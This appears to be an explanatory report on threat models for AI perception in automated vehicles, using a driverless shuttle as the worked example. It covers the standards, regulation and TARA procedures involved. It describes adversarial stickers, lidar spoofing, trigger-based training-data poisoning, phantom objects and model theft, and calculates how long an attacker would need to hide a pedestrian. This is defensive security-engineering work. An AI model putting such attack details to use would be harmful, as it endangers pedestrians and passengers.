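# Threat models for AI perception in vehicles: setting the attacker's goals, access and time, and choosing the tests

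## Vehicle perception, attacks on it, and what a threat model says

The perception component of an automated vehicle is the learned software that identifies objects, lanes, signs and free space from camera, lidar and radar data. The vehicle's later decisions depend on its output. Attackers can change what the sensors pick up, tamper with the software's training data, or copy the software and study the copy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces such attacks to research on spam filters in 2004 and on image-recognition neural networks in 2013.

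A threat model is a written statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach and know, and how long they have. For vehicle perception, it has to come before any testing, because there are dozens of published attacks and many require a kind of attacker that a given vehicle may never face.

### From sensor to brake

Cameras produce images, lidar times laser pulses to produce a 3D point cloud, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the processing of this data into stages. Software first filters, synchronises and calibrates the raw data, and may merge the streams. Trained models and hand-written rules then detect, classify and locate objects. The output is a list of objects, each with a position, a velocity and a class label.

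A single frame doesn't show how objects are moving, so a tracker links successive frames. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, in which the tracker gives each object an identifier, keeps it consistent from frame to frame, estimates the object's heading and velocity, and predicts where it will be next. The planning module then computes a trajectory that avoids the objects and obeys the traffic rules, and the control module follows that trajectory using the steering, accelerator and brakes.

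A mistake early in this chain passes to the later modules. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, that each module relies on the correctness of the one before. If the detector misses a pedestrian, she is not in the list, and the planner may compute a path through where she is standing.

A second sensor can catch the mistake, depending on where the system combines the sensor data. According to Gupta and Passerone, merging raw data or intermediate features lets a disturbance in one sensor spread into the shared representation, whereas merging finished detections keeps each sensor's results available for cross-checking. Sensor sets also differ widely between makers, so an attack that fools one camera poses a different threat to each. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla, and 13 cameras, 4 lidars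 and 6 radars for Waymo's sixth generation.

Vehicles use trained networks mostly for perception. Dede and colleagues described machine learning for planning and control as still in its infancy, but that is now out of date. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a learned "world model", a network that forecasts how the scene will develop and passes the forecast to the planner. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), also allows for designs in which the AI system controls steering and brakes directly.

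### Levels of automation, and a shuttle as example

The standard SAE J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. At Level 1 the system steers or controls speed in certain situations, and at Level 2 it does both; the human driver remains responsible for the rest. At Level 3 the system drives in certain situations, but a human must take over when prompted. At Level 4 no human has to take over in those situations, and at Level 5 the system drives in all situations. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including roads, speeds and weather, in which it is supposed to drive itself. German law has allowed Level 4 vehicles in defined operating areas since 2021, and BSI gives shuttle transport as an example.

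Consider such a shuttle, with one network that detects road users and reads signs.

| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Automation | Level 4 |
| Speed | 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) |
| Sensors | a camera at 30 frames a second, and a lidar |
| Distance of first detection | 60 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.5 s (6.9 m of travel) |
| Deceleration | 7 m/s² (13.8 m to standstill) |
| Total stopping distance | 20.7 m |

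The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, plus the distance the shuttle travels during the delay. So the shuttle can stop for a pedestrian in its path only if the network has detected her by the time she is 20.7 m away. The shuttle covers the 39.3 m from 60 m to that point in 2.8 s, and the camera records about 85 frames in that time. If one correct detection is enough to start the brakes (a simplification), an attacker who wants a collision has to keep her out of the object list for that whole stretch, and has to deal with the lidar as well.

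### Kinds of attack

The most familiar attack changes the input to create an adversarial example, which is an input made on purpose so that a learned model gets it wrong. BSI gives the example of a stop sign that the software recognises as a 100 km/h speed limit after a small alteration. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) distinguishes targeted attacks, where the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, from untargeted ones, where any wrong answer will do. The difference is large for a shuttle, because misreading a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit might raise its speed, while misreading it as a no-parking sign would not.

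An attacker can also aim a signal at the sensor without changing the scene. Lidar is an obvious target because it plays a crucial role in Level 4 driving, according to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), the attacker sends electromagnetic interference at another car's lidar so that that car's detection model no longer detects the attacker's car. Altered scenes and aimed signals dominate the research, and Khan and colleagues found that 41 of the 48 studies they examined manipulated the input in one of these ways.

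Poisoning happens earlier, during training. In BSI's example, the attacker adds mislabeled pictures of signs bearing a yellow sticky note to the training data. The trained network misreads any sign with such a note but still reads clean signs correctly. Ordinary tests use clean signs, so they are unlikely to reveal the manipulation.

An attacker may also copy the model, which the literature calls model extraction. Anyone who can query the network often enough can train an imitation from its answers, and an attacker with access to the hardware or the files may be able to take the original. *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who takes the perception algorithms out of a car to sell them on the black market. The copying does not immediately harm anyone on the road. But NIST notes that adversarial examples prepared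 on one model often work on another, so someone with a good copy can take their time preparing an attack and try it on the real vehicle only once.

### The fields of a threat model

A threat model starts with what needs to be protected. Gupta and Passerone list inputs, training and operating data, models, outputs and interfaces. Hoque and Hasan, in *Autonomous Driving Security*, add log data and even the manufacturer's reputation. The shuttle's passengers and the people around it need a correct object list while the vehicle is moving. The network's supplier will also want to keep the weights (the numbers fixed in training) secret, which requires different tests.

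The attacker's goal can refer to the perception component or to the vehicle. Khan and colleagues sort goals by the perception error: a wrong label, a missed or phantom object, or a misplaced lane. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) instead defines the goal as making the car stop or leave its lane. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) models driving as a set of modes with switches between them, and the attacker can aim for one mode, such as "Stopped". If that is the goal, a small false obstacle is enough, and it hardly matters how well the shuttle resists misreading speed limits. The attacker's motive also belongs with the goal, and it need not be violent. Hoque and Hasan list insurance fraud by the car's own owner as one possible motive.

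Access may be physical, remote or privileged. Privileged access means that the attacker can alter stored data, software or the model itself. Gupta and Passerone avoid granting all three at once. Threat models can differ widely in the access they assume. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) assumes an attacker who is already inside the software and can change data between the sensor and the model, but has no physical access to the vehicle's hardware. A person with a doctored roadside sign has roughly the opposite access, since they can change the physical scene but not the software.

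The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model's internals, to black-box, where the attacker sees at most its outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. Equipment is separate from knowledge, though authors often include it under "capability". Gupta and Passerone place a printed patch against a camera at the low end, a calibrated laser against lidar in the middle, and software-defined radio against radar somewhat higher.

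Threat models for AI tend to leave out how long an attacker needs or has. NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and Khan and colleagues use seven dimensions, but neither scheme includes time. Vehicle engineers have to include it, because a weakness that takes a laboratory a year to exploit poses a different risk from one that a passer-by can exploit in ten minutes. Time is one of the factors scored in the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the automotive procedure for rating such risks.

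The last field states what the threat model rules out. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a large screen on the back of the car, but cannot see the victim's real-time outputs or planned route. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the attacker full knowledge of one camera model but no access to the other sensors, the control code or the driving rules. Many attack papers also require the altered object to look innocent to people, but this one does not, because nobody is at the wheel to notice it. The same reasoning applies to a driverless shuttle, although a passenger might notice the object and complain.

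### Why a robustness figure needs a threat model

Suppose a supplier reports that the shuttle's network withstands 95% of attacks. The tests could have used random stickers on stop signs or an attacker with the network's full weights and a month to prepare. The result also depends on the perturbation budget, the limit a test sets on how far the attacker may change the input. The percentage alone doesn't show what counted as a successful attack.

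Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how much these details can matter. They took published attacks that hide traffic signs from a detector and tried them on four commercial car models, without knowledge of the cars' software. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6%. On the commercial cars the rate was 6.67%, and 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, stand-in model and car showed no effect.

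The attack worked every time in the remaining combinations, including one for which the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%. The average therefore understates the risk to an affected car.

Part of the explanation is how success is defined. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly remember a sign, once detected, until the car has passed it. To hide the sign from such a system, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when a detection could be stored, and a per-frame success rate does not measure this.

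A reported success rate can also depend on access and speed conditions that the figure doesn't show. *PhantomLiDAR* reports success above 80% for an attacker who can get within 4 m of the victim's lidar. In the tests on moving vehicles, the victim drove below 10 km/h, a limit the experimenters chose for safety. These results don't establish whether the attack would succeed or fail against a shuttle at 50 km/h. Results for defences also depend on the attacker used in the tests. According to NIST, stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that researchers had evaluated against weak attackers.

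### Attacks, faults and bad weather

A threat model covers an attacker's sticker on a stop sign but not snow, though either can make the network miss the sign. NIST excludes ordinary inaccuracy and design flaws from its scope, and Gupta and Passerone treat rain, fog, darkness and occlusion as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, not as attacks. Safety analysis covers failures that don't involve an attacker. Functional safety deals with components that break, and safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with components that work as designed but not well enough for the situation. Yan and Yin devote part of their survey to the link between adversarial examples and SOTIF.

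Monteuuis and colleagues suggest that a meteorological hazard could count as a "passive attacker", so that safety and security engineers can work from one scheme. A single scheme has some appeal for record-keeping, but it blurs the difference between weather and an attacker. Engineers can estimate from records how often it snows on the shuttle's route, and fixing one sign does not make snow more likely to cover another. An attacker chooses the place and time and may change method after a repair, so past driving is a poor basis for estimating how often the sticker attack will occur.

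Weather and light belong in the threat model as conditions the attacker can wait for. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that cause a vehicle to misidentify a sign only when its own headlights strike them at night. The patches are very hard to notice by day, and a daylight test drive would not trigger the error.

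## Who writes the threat model

The carmaker is responsible for a road vehicle's threat model but rarely writes all of it. Regulators require a risk assessment and name some of the threats it must cover. Standards committees define the terms and the procedure. The supplier of the perception component knows the neural network well but may know little about the vehicle. An outside laboratory tests part of the result. Neither the UN rules nor the main industry standard specifies which attacker to assume for cameras or lidar, so engineers at the carmaker and the supplier have to decide.

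### Regulators

The central legal text is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In countries that apply R155, carmakers need approval under it for each vehicle type. The EU has required this for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all newly registered vehicles since July 2024, as Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci note in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*.

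R155 requires the manufacturer to identify the vehicle's critical elements and perform an "exhaustive risk assessment" that covers the elements, their interactions and any external systems. The manufacturer must then protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protection before approval. The approval authority must refuse a vehicle if the manufacturer has skipped any of these steps.

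An annex to R155 lists about 30 kinds of threat that every assessment has to consider. Most concern servers, communication channels, software updates and access to the vehicle's data. The annex mentions sensors in three places. It lists interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet to disturb a gearbox sensor. It also suggests comparing data from different sources to counter falsified driving data. It doesn't mention cameras, lidar or learned models.

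The remedies UNECE prescribes are poorly suited to attacks on perception. For interference with sensors, it prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, and for manipulated sensors, measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Neither would stop someone from putting a sticker on a stop sign, because that person never touches the shuttle or its networks. R155 can still cover the sticker, because the manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk" and must find another remedy where the listed one is not sufficient. But doctored road signs are not a listed threat, and only the omission of a listed threat is an explicit ground for refusal. If an assessment left them out, the authority would have to argue that it was not exhaustive.

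Regulators at a 2022 workshop for countries that are party to the UN vehicle agreements concluded that R155 had its main effect through its threat analysis requirements, and that the annex should not become a checklist. The session report is in *UN R155* (2022), part of GlobalAutoRegs' archive of vehicle regulation.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. In *Assessing High-Risk Systems*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) read this as covering adversarial attacks as well as malfunctions and changes in the data. They match the article with concrete checks, including stress tests, redundant components, a way to hand control to a human, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. For red teaming, they check only whether it takes place and don't specify which attacker the testers should play.

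According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Act does not apply directly to AI systems that EU vehicle-approval law already governs, which include many safety-related functions. Instead, EU legislators have to write the Act's high-risk requirements into the vehicle-approval law. There were no drafts of these changes when the firm published its analysis in March 2025.

A UN regulation on automated driving systems is further along. The UN forum for vehicle rules approved it on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as part of the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules require manufacturers to provide rigorous testing, audited safety governance, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulation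 is still legally a draft in December 2026, with the provisional number 185. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than one-fifth of them do.

The draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. It also contains cyber security requirements, which the UN's cyber security group had on its April 2026 agenda, according to the same site. If the final text keeps this approach, the shuttle's maker will have to justify its choice of attacker in writing, because no official test will specify the attacker.

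### Standards bodies

Carmakers turn to ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), for the procedure. The standard is voluntary, and R155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an approval authority's staff should know.

The standard's definitions link the harm to the attacker. A damage scenario is an adverse consequence that affects a road user, such as a collision with a pedestrian. A threat scenario is a potential cause of it, such as someone making the detector miss the pedestrian. An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that brings about the threat scenario, and the attacker is the "person, group, or organization" that carries out those actions. This definition doesn't include the attacker's skill, motive or access, so analysts have to add these themselves.

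Costantino and colleagues criticise the standard for specifying what a company must do but not how. The standard has no list of threats and sets no level of risk at which a company must act. Two carmakers can therefore analyse the same kind of component, reach different conclusions and both comply. Costantino and colleagues suggest that the standard could adopt R155's list of threats. That would make assessments more uniform, but it would add little for cameras and lidar, which aren't named in the list.

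ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe behaviour that arises because an AI component performs too poorly, contains a systematic error or runs on faulty hardware. Engineers can use it to set requirements for the shuttle's training data and detection performance. They still need ISO/SAE 21434 to analyse deliberate attacks, and the carmaker has to combine the two.

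### Carmaker and supplier

The unit of analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 is the item, the component or set of components that carries out a vehicle-level function. For the shuttle, the item is the automated driving function, which includes the sensors, planner and control software as well as the detection network. The network alone is not an item because it only supplies a list of objects. An analyst has to look at the whole item to see whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision, so this part of the threat model belongs to the carmaker.

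*TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of threat modelling is selecting which threats to keep. The analysts studied the driving computer of a planned Level 4 vehicle for public transport. They identified 14 assets and drew a diagram of the data flows, from which a Microsoft threat-modelling tool generated 550 threats. They then removed duplicates and threats that existing controls could handle, and grouped the rest into 40 threat scenarios. The tool's automotive template did not fully cover autonomous driving, so a threat to perception could be missing from the 550.

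If the carmaker buys the network, the supplier has to do part of the analysis. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under R155, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, and they must pass security requirements on to any supplier whose part could introduce a risk. UN working groups are discussing approvals for single components, according to a September 2026 session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). For now, the carmaker remains responsible to the approval authority for the network, even if a supplier trained it.

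The customer and supplier divide the work in what ISO/SAE calls a cybersecurity interface agreement. For the shuttle, this agreement might assign the main questions as follows.

| Question | Who is best placed to answer |
| --- | --- |
| Which perception errors cause a collision, and how long must they last? | Carmaker |
| Which changes to the input make the network err? | Supplier |
| Which training data came from outside the company? | Supplier |
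| Who can get near the shuttle, its depot and the signs on its route? | Operator, through the carmaker |
| Can the lidar or the planner catch the network's mistake? | Carmaker |

Sometimes a part is developed before it has a customer. The standard calls a part "out-of-context" when its developer has no specific item in mind, and gives the example of a processing unit with assumed security requirements that will go into different items. The developer of such a part has to make assumptions about both the vehicle and the attacker.

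Suppose the supplier of the shuttle's network had assumed a top speed of 30 km/h. With the same sensors, delay and brakes, the vehicle would need 9.1 m to stop. An attacker would have to hide a pedestrian for 6.1 seconds, or about 183 frames, so the supplier could reasonably dismiss an attack that works for only three seconds. At the shuttle's actual speed of 50 km/h, hiding the pedestrian for 2.8 seconds is enough, so the supplier's conclusion no longer holds, even though the network is the same. The carmaker can notice this only if the supplier wrote down the speed it assumed.

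A supplier may not want to reveal its model's weights or training data to the carmaker, which makes it harder for them to exchange information. R155 requires manufacturers and suppliers to give the approval authority enough information for its checks, in confidence, even where this includes trade secrets. But the carmaker has to secure its own access by contract.

### The outside laboratory

The approval authority, or a laboratory that acts for it, first checks the carmaker's documents and then tests a vehicle. UNECE requires the testers to work by sampling and to focus on the risks rated high in the carmaker's assessment. The carmaker's ratings therefore influence the tests that are meant to check its work. If the carmaker has rated stickers on road signs as a low risk, the laboratory can still test them but has little reason to.

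These tests check whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. If the documents omit an attacker, they contain no measure against that attacker for the laboratory to check. Suppliers can also work directly with outside auditors, as ZF did with BSI.

### Why a machine-learning engineer cannot choose the attacker alone

A machine-learning engineer knows which changes to an image make the network fail and how to search for worse ones, so the obvious attacker to test is one who knows all the weights and can change any pixel slightly. Whether such a person could get at the shuttle's camera data depends on its depot, wiring and maintenance contracts, and the engineer can't judge that from the network's error rates.

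A domain expert knows the vehicle function and its conditions of use well enough to say which attacks matter and what error is tolerable. The shuttle can tolerate missing a pedestrian in one frame, but not in every frame until it is too late to brake. The expert may also object to treating a phantom pedestrian as harmless, because braking at 7 m/s² can throw standing passengers to the floor. An attacker who wants to injure someone could therefore make the shuttle detect a phantom pedestrian instead of hiding a real one.

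General security knowledge can also point to the wrong attacker. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from engine control. One of the rating methods in ISO/SAE 21434 treats network attacks as highly feasible and attacks that need physical access as the least feasible. This is misleading for engine controllers, because the typical attacker is the owner or a tuning workshop, with unlimited time and physical access to the car. Remote attacks on these controllers are uncommon and difficult.

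Oberti and colleagues correct the ratings with an index based on Twitter posts about tuning. When they used only recent posts, attacks through the car's diagnostic port moved ahead of direct physical ones. The index measures how much people talk about a modification, which may differ from how often they make it. Still, a mechanic could have pointed out the original error. The same rating method works poorly for doctored road signs, where the attacker has to be physically present but needs no access to the vehicle.

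### The Sandia process

Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, propose a procedure that brings both kinds of knowledge into one team. Their paper, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, adapts an ordinary red-team exercise in eight steps.

1. Define the goal and scope. This sets the rules of engagement and the threat model, and establishes how the learned component affects the purpose of the whole system.
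2. Staff the team. It needs experts in machine learning and in attacks on machine learning who also understand the domain, the system and the component.
3. Gather information. The team reads the documentation, interviews the developers if possible, and searches public sources for ways to subvert the component.
4. Find the access points. The team follows the data from input to output and notes where someone could interfere. For the shuttle, this would include the road scene, the sensors, the stored model file and the update process.
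5. Look for weaknesses. The team examines the model and the infrastructure around it, and plans how to exploit what it finds. It also plans tests of ordinary performance.
6. Carry out the attacks and tests. The team records the effects on the model and on the rest of the system.
7. Analyse the impact. The team works out how serious each finding is for the system's purpose, and can repeat any earlier step if it discovers a gap.
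8. Report. The report recommends remedies and states what the team could not assess for lack of data or access.

The expert on attacks against machine learning coordinates the details of the attacks, with input from experts on the domain and on the system's mission. The team ranks the possible attacks by the assessment's goals and the access that the threat model allows. For the shuttle, the attack expert would choose the technique for hiding a pedestrian, and the domain experts would help decide whether to spend the time on that or on phantom obstacles.

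The threat model is part of the first step, but the team doesn't assemble until the second, and Smith and colleagues don't specify who writes the threat model before the experts arrive. A carmaker could close this gap by having the domain and attack experts agree on the scope before any testing begins.

Smith and colleagues also rate how much each part of the assessment needs various materials. For attacks on the model, they rate the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model as critical, but the operational environment as optional. That is reasonable for an attack on digital inputs. When an attacker uses a sticker or a laser against a moving shuttle, the outcome can depend on speed, light and distance, so the environment should count as critical too. The process is a starting point. Smith and colleagues don't report an assessment that used it, so they haven't shown whether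 mixed teams choose more realistic attackers.

### How far experts disagree

Two teams with the right experts may still reach different answers. Benyahya and colleagues find that six of the seven steps in the usual threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) depend on expert opinion. There is little direct evidence of how much those opinions differ. Benyahya and colleagues found little research on the objectivity of experts who assess automated vehicles, but they cite a workshop, which Khastgir and colleagues reported in 2017, where experience and cultural bias influenced the results of a hazard analysis, the safety counterpart of a TARA.

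The weights in an impact formula can matter as much as the experts' judgement of the facts. Benyahya and colleagues describe the conventional formula, which counts safety and financial harm ten times as much as operational and privacy harm. They apply it to an attack that links a vehicle's data to a person, with major harm to privacy and negligible harm otherwise, and the resulting impact rating is negligible. When they choose the weights to suit the attack and the sensitivity of the data, the rating rises to moderate.

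Their proposal, TARA 2.0, is a version of the procedure for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. It covers more privacy threats, and it includes the automation level in the feasibility rating, because a human who can intervene may stop an attack. It also gives each attack path an "objectivity index", which is the mean of four scores between 0 and 1:

O = (c + r + m + p) / 4

Here c stands for the experts' certainty, r for peer review (whether one group or several did the analysis), m for the use of measurable tools, and p for impartiality. In the trial on the public-transport vehicle, r was 1 because several experts took part, but p was only 0.5 because they came from carmakers.

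The low impartiality score is useful to an approval authority, since carmakers' staff are rating risks that their employer would have to pay to remove. But the experts assign the scores themselves, and the index doesn't show whether they agreed. If one group rated a sticker attack on the shuttle easy and another rated it nearly impossible, r could still be 1. The index also counts confidence as objectivity, so an overconfident expert improves the score.

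TARA 2.0 could rank new attacks on perception too low. It gives priority to attack paths that have a high impact, are easy to carry out and have a high objectivity index. In the trial, the experts were more certain about GPS spoofing, which is well documented, than about the privacy attack. They would probably be uncertain about a newly published lidar attack too, and this would lower its priority, even though uncertainty is a good reason to test an attack early. Having two groups rate each attack separately and recording the difference would be more informative. Benyahya and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on experts for several steps.

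### Attackers in research papers

Researchers who publish attacks choose the attacker, build the attack and decide what counts as success. They don't have to negotiate these choices, and no carmaker or operator has to confirm that such an attacker exists.

Researchers who write their own threat models can find weaknesses that no official list contains, but they also have a reason to assume an attacker for whom the attack works. A carmaker has a reason to rule attackers out, because each one it excludes saves tests and perhaps a redesign. Published attacks are therefore good candidates for the carmaker's list, but someone has to check each one against the actual vehicle and route.

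*Beyond Crash* describes an attack that uses a car with a screen on its back. A machine-learning engineer can find out whether the screen would fool the shuttle's network, and the operator knows whether private cars ever drive in front of the shuttle. If the shuttle runs in a bus lane, private cars seldom drive in front of it, so the carmaker might leave this attacker out. It should record the bus lane as the reason, because the exclusion no longer holds if the operator moves the shuttle to an ordinary road.

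## From the vehicle's function to the attacker's goal

In a TARA, analysts start with the vehicle's function and consider the attacker later. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig et al., 2022) describes two processes. In one, analysts list what is worth protecting, describe the harm from losing it, and rate the impact. In the other, they work out how an attacker could cause that harm and rate how feasible the attack is. They combine the two ratings to get the risk. This order suits perception because engineers can agree on how bad a missed pedestrian would be before they know whether the attacker will use a sticker or a laser.

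### The item and its assets

The item definition records the boundary of the analysis, the functions inside it, a preliminary architecture and the operating environment. For the shuttle, the boundary encloses the whole automated driving function, which carries passengers along a route without a driver. Road signs, pedestrians and other cars are part of the environment.

An asset is something that matters to a person or company with a stake in the vehicle and that an attacker would find worth attacking. For each asset, analysts decide whether they must protect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. In *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Ghosh (2024) carries out a full threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of a camera-based object classifier and lists seven assets, including the camera's view, the raw image, the computer hardware and the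 classifier's code.

On the shuttle, the camera images and lidar points need integrity, since an altered image can hide a pedestrian. The object list needs integrity and availability, but a correct list that arrives a second late doesn't count as available. The network's weights need integrity and confidentiality, because a thief can use a copy to prepare attacks. Recorded video of passengers needs confidentiality, though a leak wouldn't cause a collision.

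### Damage scenarios and impact

For each property that an asset could lose, analysts write a damage scenario and rate it from negligible to severe under four headings. Plausible first ratings for the shuttle are:

| Damage scenario | Safety | Money | Operation | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shuttle hits a pedestrian | Severe | Major | Severe | Negligible |
| It brakes hard for nothing and standing passengers fall | Major | Moderate | Moderate | Negligible |
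| It stops and can't continue | Negligible | Moderate | Severe | Negligible |
| Video of passengers becomes public | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Moderate |
| A rival obtains the network | Negligible | Major | Negligible | Negligible |

These impact ratings follow the criteria Ghosh takes from ISO/SAE 21434. A severe safety impact means life-threatening or fatal injuries, and a severe operational impact means the loss or impairment of a core vehicle function. A stranded shuttle therefore gets a severe operational rating even if everyone on board is unharmed.

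Scoring each heading separately preserves information that a single score would lose. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives an example with roadside units that an attacker has taken over. False speed-limit notices get 0 for privacy but 2 for safety, because confused drivers may have light or moderate accidents. Raising the speed that the units enforce gets 3 for safety, because it could severely injure several people, including pedestrians. The method also accounts for how well a driver could control the outcome, but the shuttle has no driver.

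Ghosh instead keeps only the heading that covers the root cause of each damage scenario. Traffic violations, such as misclassifying a school bus or an object at a pedestrian crossing, count as moderate financial damage. Injuries have their own damage scenario, but an engineer who reads only the line on traffic violations would see a small problem with fines.

The last row of the shuttle's table is also awkward because the criteria for financial damage refer to the road user, but here the supplier bears the loss. Ghosh rates the loss of the classifier's intellectual property as major under the same wording. A carmaker that wants to count its supplier's losses should record that it has widened the definition.

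### Five goals

Several threat scenarios can lead to the same damage. A collision with a pedestrian could result from an altered object at the roadside, a signal aimed at the lidar, poisoned training data or a replaced model file. To find these scenarios, Ghosh uses STRIDE, a software security checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Ghosh leaves out repudiation and elevation of privilege and identifies 23 threats to the seven assets.

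The checklist helps analysts cover every asset, but it doesn't separate threats well by consequence. In Ghosh's analysis, the same threats appear under each of the first five damage scenarios, from injury to lost intellectual property. "Spoofing the camera's view" could mean hiding a real pedestrian or adding a fake one, which would affect the shuttle differently. Sorting the attacker's goals by effect is more useful.

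**Hiding an object** can cause a collision at full speed. On the shuttle, the attacker has to keep this up for 2.8 seconds.

**Inventing an object** is easier if a single detection is enough to trigger braking. Requiring several detections in a row makes it harder to invent an object but easier to hide a real one, so a carmaker needs to know which of these two goals concerns it more. The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), which EU member states prepared with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers placed fake road signs in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The signs made one manufacturer's autopilot stop the car in the middle of the road.

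**Changing an object's class or place** leaves it in the list of detected objects with the wrong details. If the network places a pedestrian two metres to the side, on the pavement, the planner may drive on as if she were not there. If it labels her a post, the planner may not allow for her stepping into the road.

**Slowing perception down** matters mainly at short range. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) gives flickering lights as a possible means. If they add half a second to the shuttle's delay before braking, its stopping distance grows from 20.7 m to just under 28 m. The shuttle can still stop in time for a pedestrian whom the network detects at 60 m. But if she steps out from behind a parked van 25 m ahead, the shuttle hits her at about 22 km/h, whereas it could have stopped in time without the added delay.

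**Stopping the service** may not require any perception error. A person can stand in front of the shuttle, and it will stay stopped because it detects them correctly.

### Who has these goals, and what they have done so far

| Kind of person | Likely goal against the shuttle |
| --- | --- |
| Prankster | Stop it, or make it brake for a phantom |
| Vandal | Stop it in order to damage it |
| Fraudster | Cause hard braking and claim for an injury |
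| Thief | Stop it to rob the passengers, or copy the network |
| Competitor | Disrupt the service, or copy the network |
| State | Make many vehicles fail at a chosen moment |

Most documented interference with driverless cars so far consists of stopping and damaging them. In Denver, a man has been pulling up in front of Waymo robotaxis, trapping them with traffic cones and throwing eggs at them. Stumpf reported on 3 December 2026 that police had counted around 30 incidents since the service began there in September (*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*).

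The man who trapped Waymos in traffic cones and egged them could be a prankster, a vandal or a competitor. According to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026), his car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival rideshare firm. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, identifies the rival as Lyft but calls the man's motives hazy. Waymo puts its total cost at about $2,000. The district attorney's office has not brought charges because it believes there was no crime without damage, but it is collecting evidence of possible damage. A threat model shouldn't assume that fear of prosecution will deter such people.

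The cones work because Waymo's cars treat them as marking a no-go zone. The perception software recognises the cones correctly and the car does what its designers intended, so a more robust detector would not help.

Other cases were more violent. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an attack in San Francisco in May 2026, in which two vandals shattered the windscreen of an immobilised Waymo with a passenger in the front seat. For about ten minutes, the passenger could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Barmann also reports that prosecutors charged a man in 2025 over four vandalism incidents in the city. In Los Angeles, police arrested a man after an attack on a Waymo on 11 July 2026, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

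In light of the San Francisco attack, the safety rating for "It stops and can't continue" in the shuttle's table should rise from negligible to at least major. Passengers in a stationary shuttle may be unable to get away from someone who wants to hurt them.

These cases also cast doubt on a common assumption about which attackers are realistic. In *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology*, Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues (2025) score adversarial visual input at 3.8 and physical destruction of sensors at 2.8. They expect the destruction to be rare because it is "loud and obvious". Being loud and obvious clearly did not deter the attackers in San Francisco and Denver, but they targeted whole cars, not sensors specifically, so these cases don't refute the prediction.

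The NIS Cooperation Group wrote in January 2026 that there was no recorded attack directly on a vehicle's onboard AI. It warned that such an attack would be hard to prove or trace to anyone, so some may have gone unnoticed. Its experts considered these attacks plausible. The top 14 of the 107 risks they assessed include adversarial techniques against the driving system and a hostile state changing the system during training so that it misreads the road in particular situations abroad.

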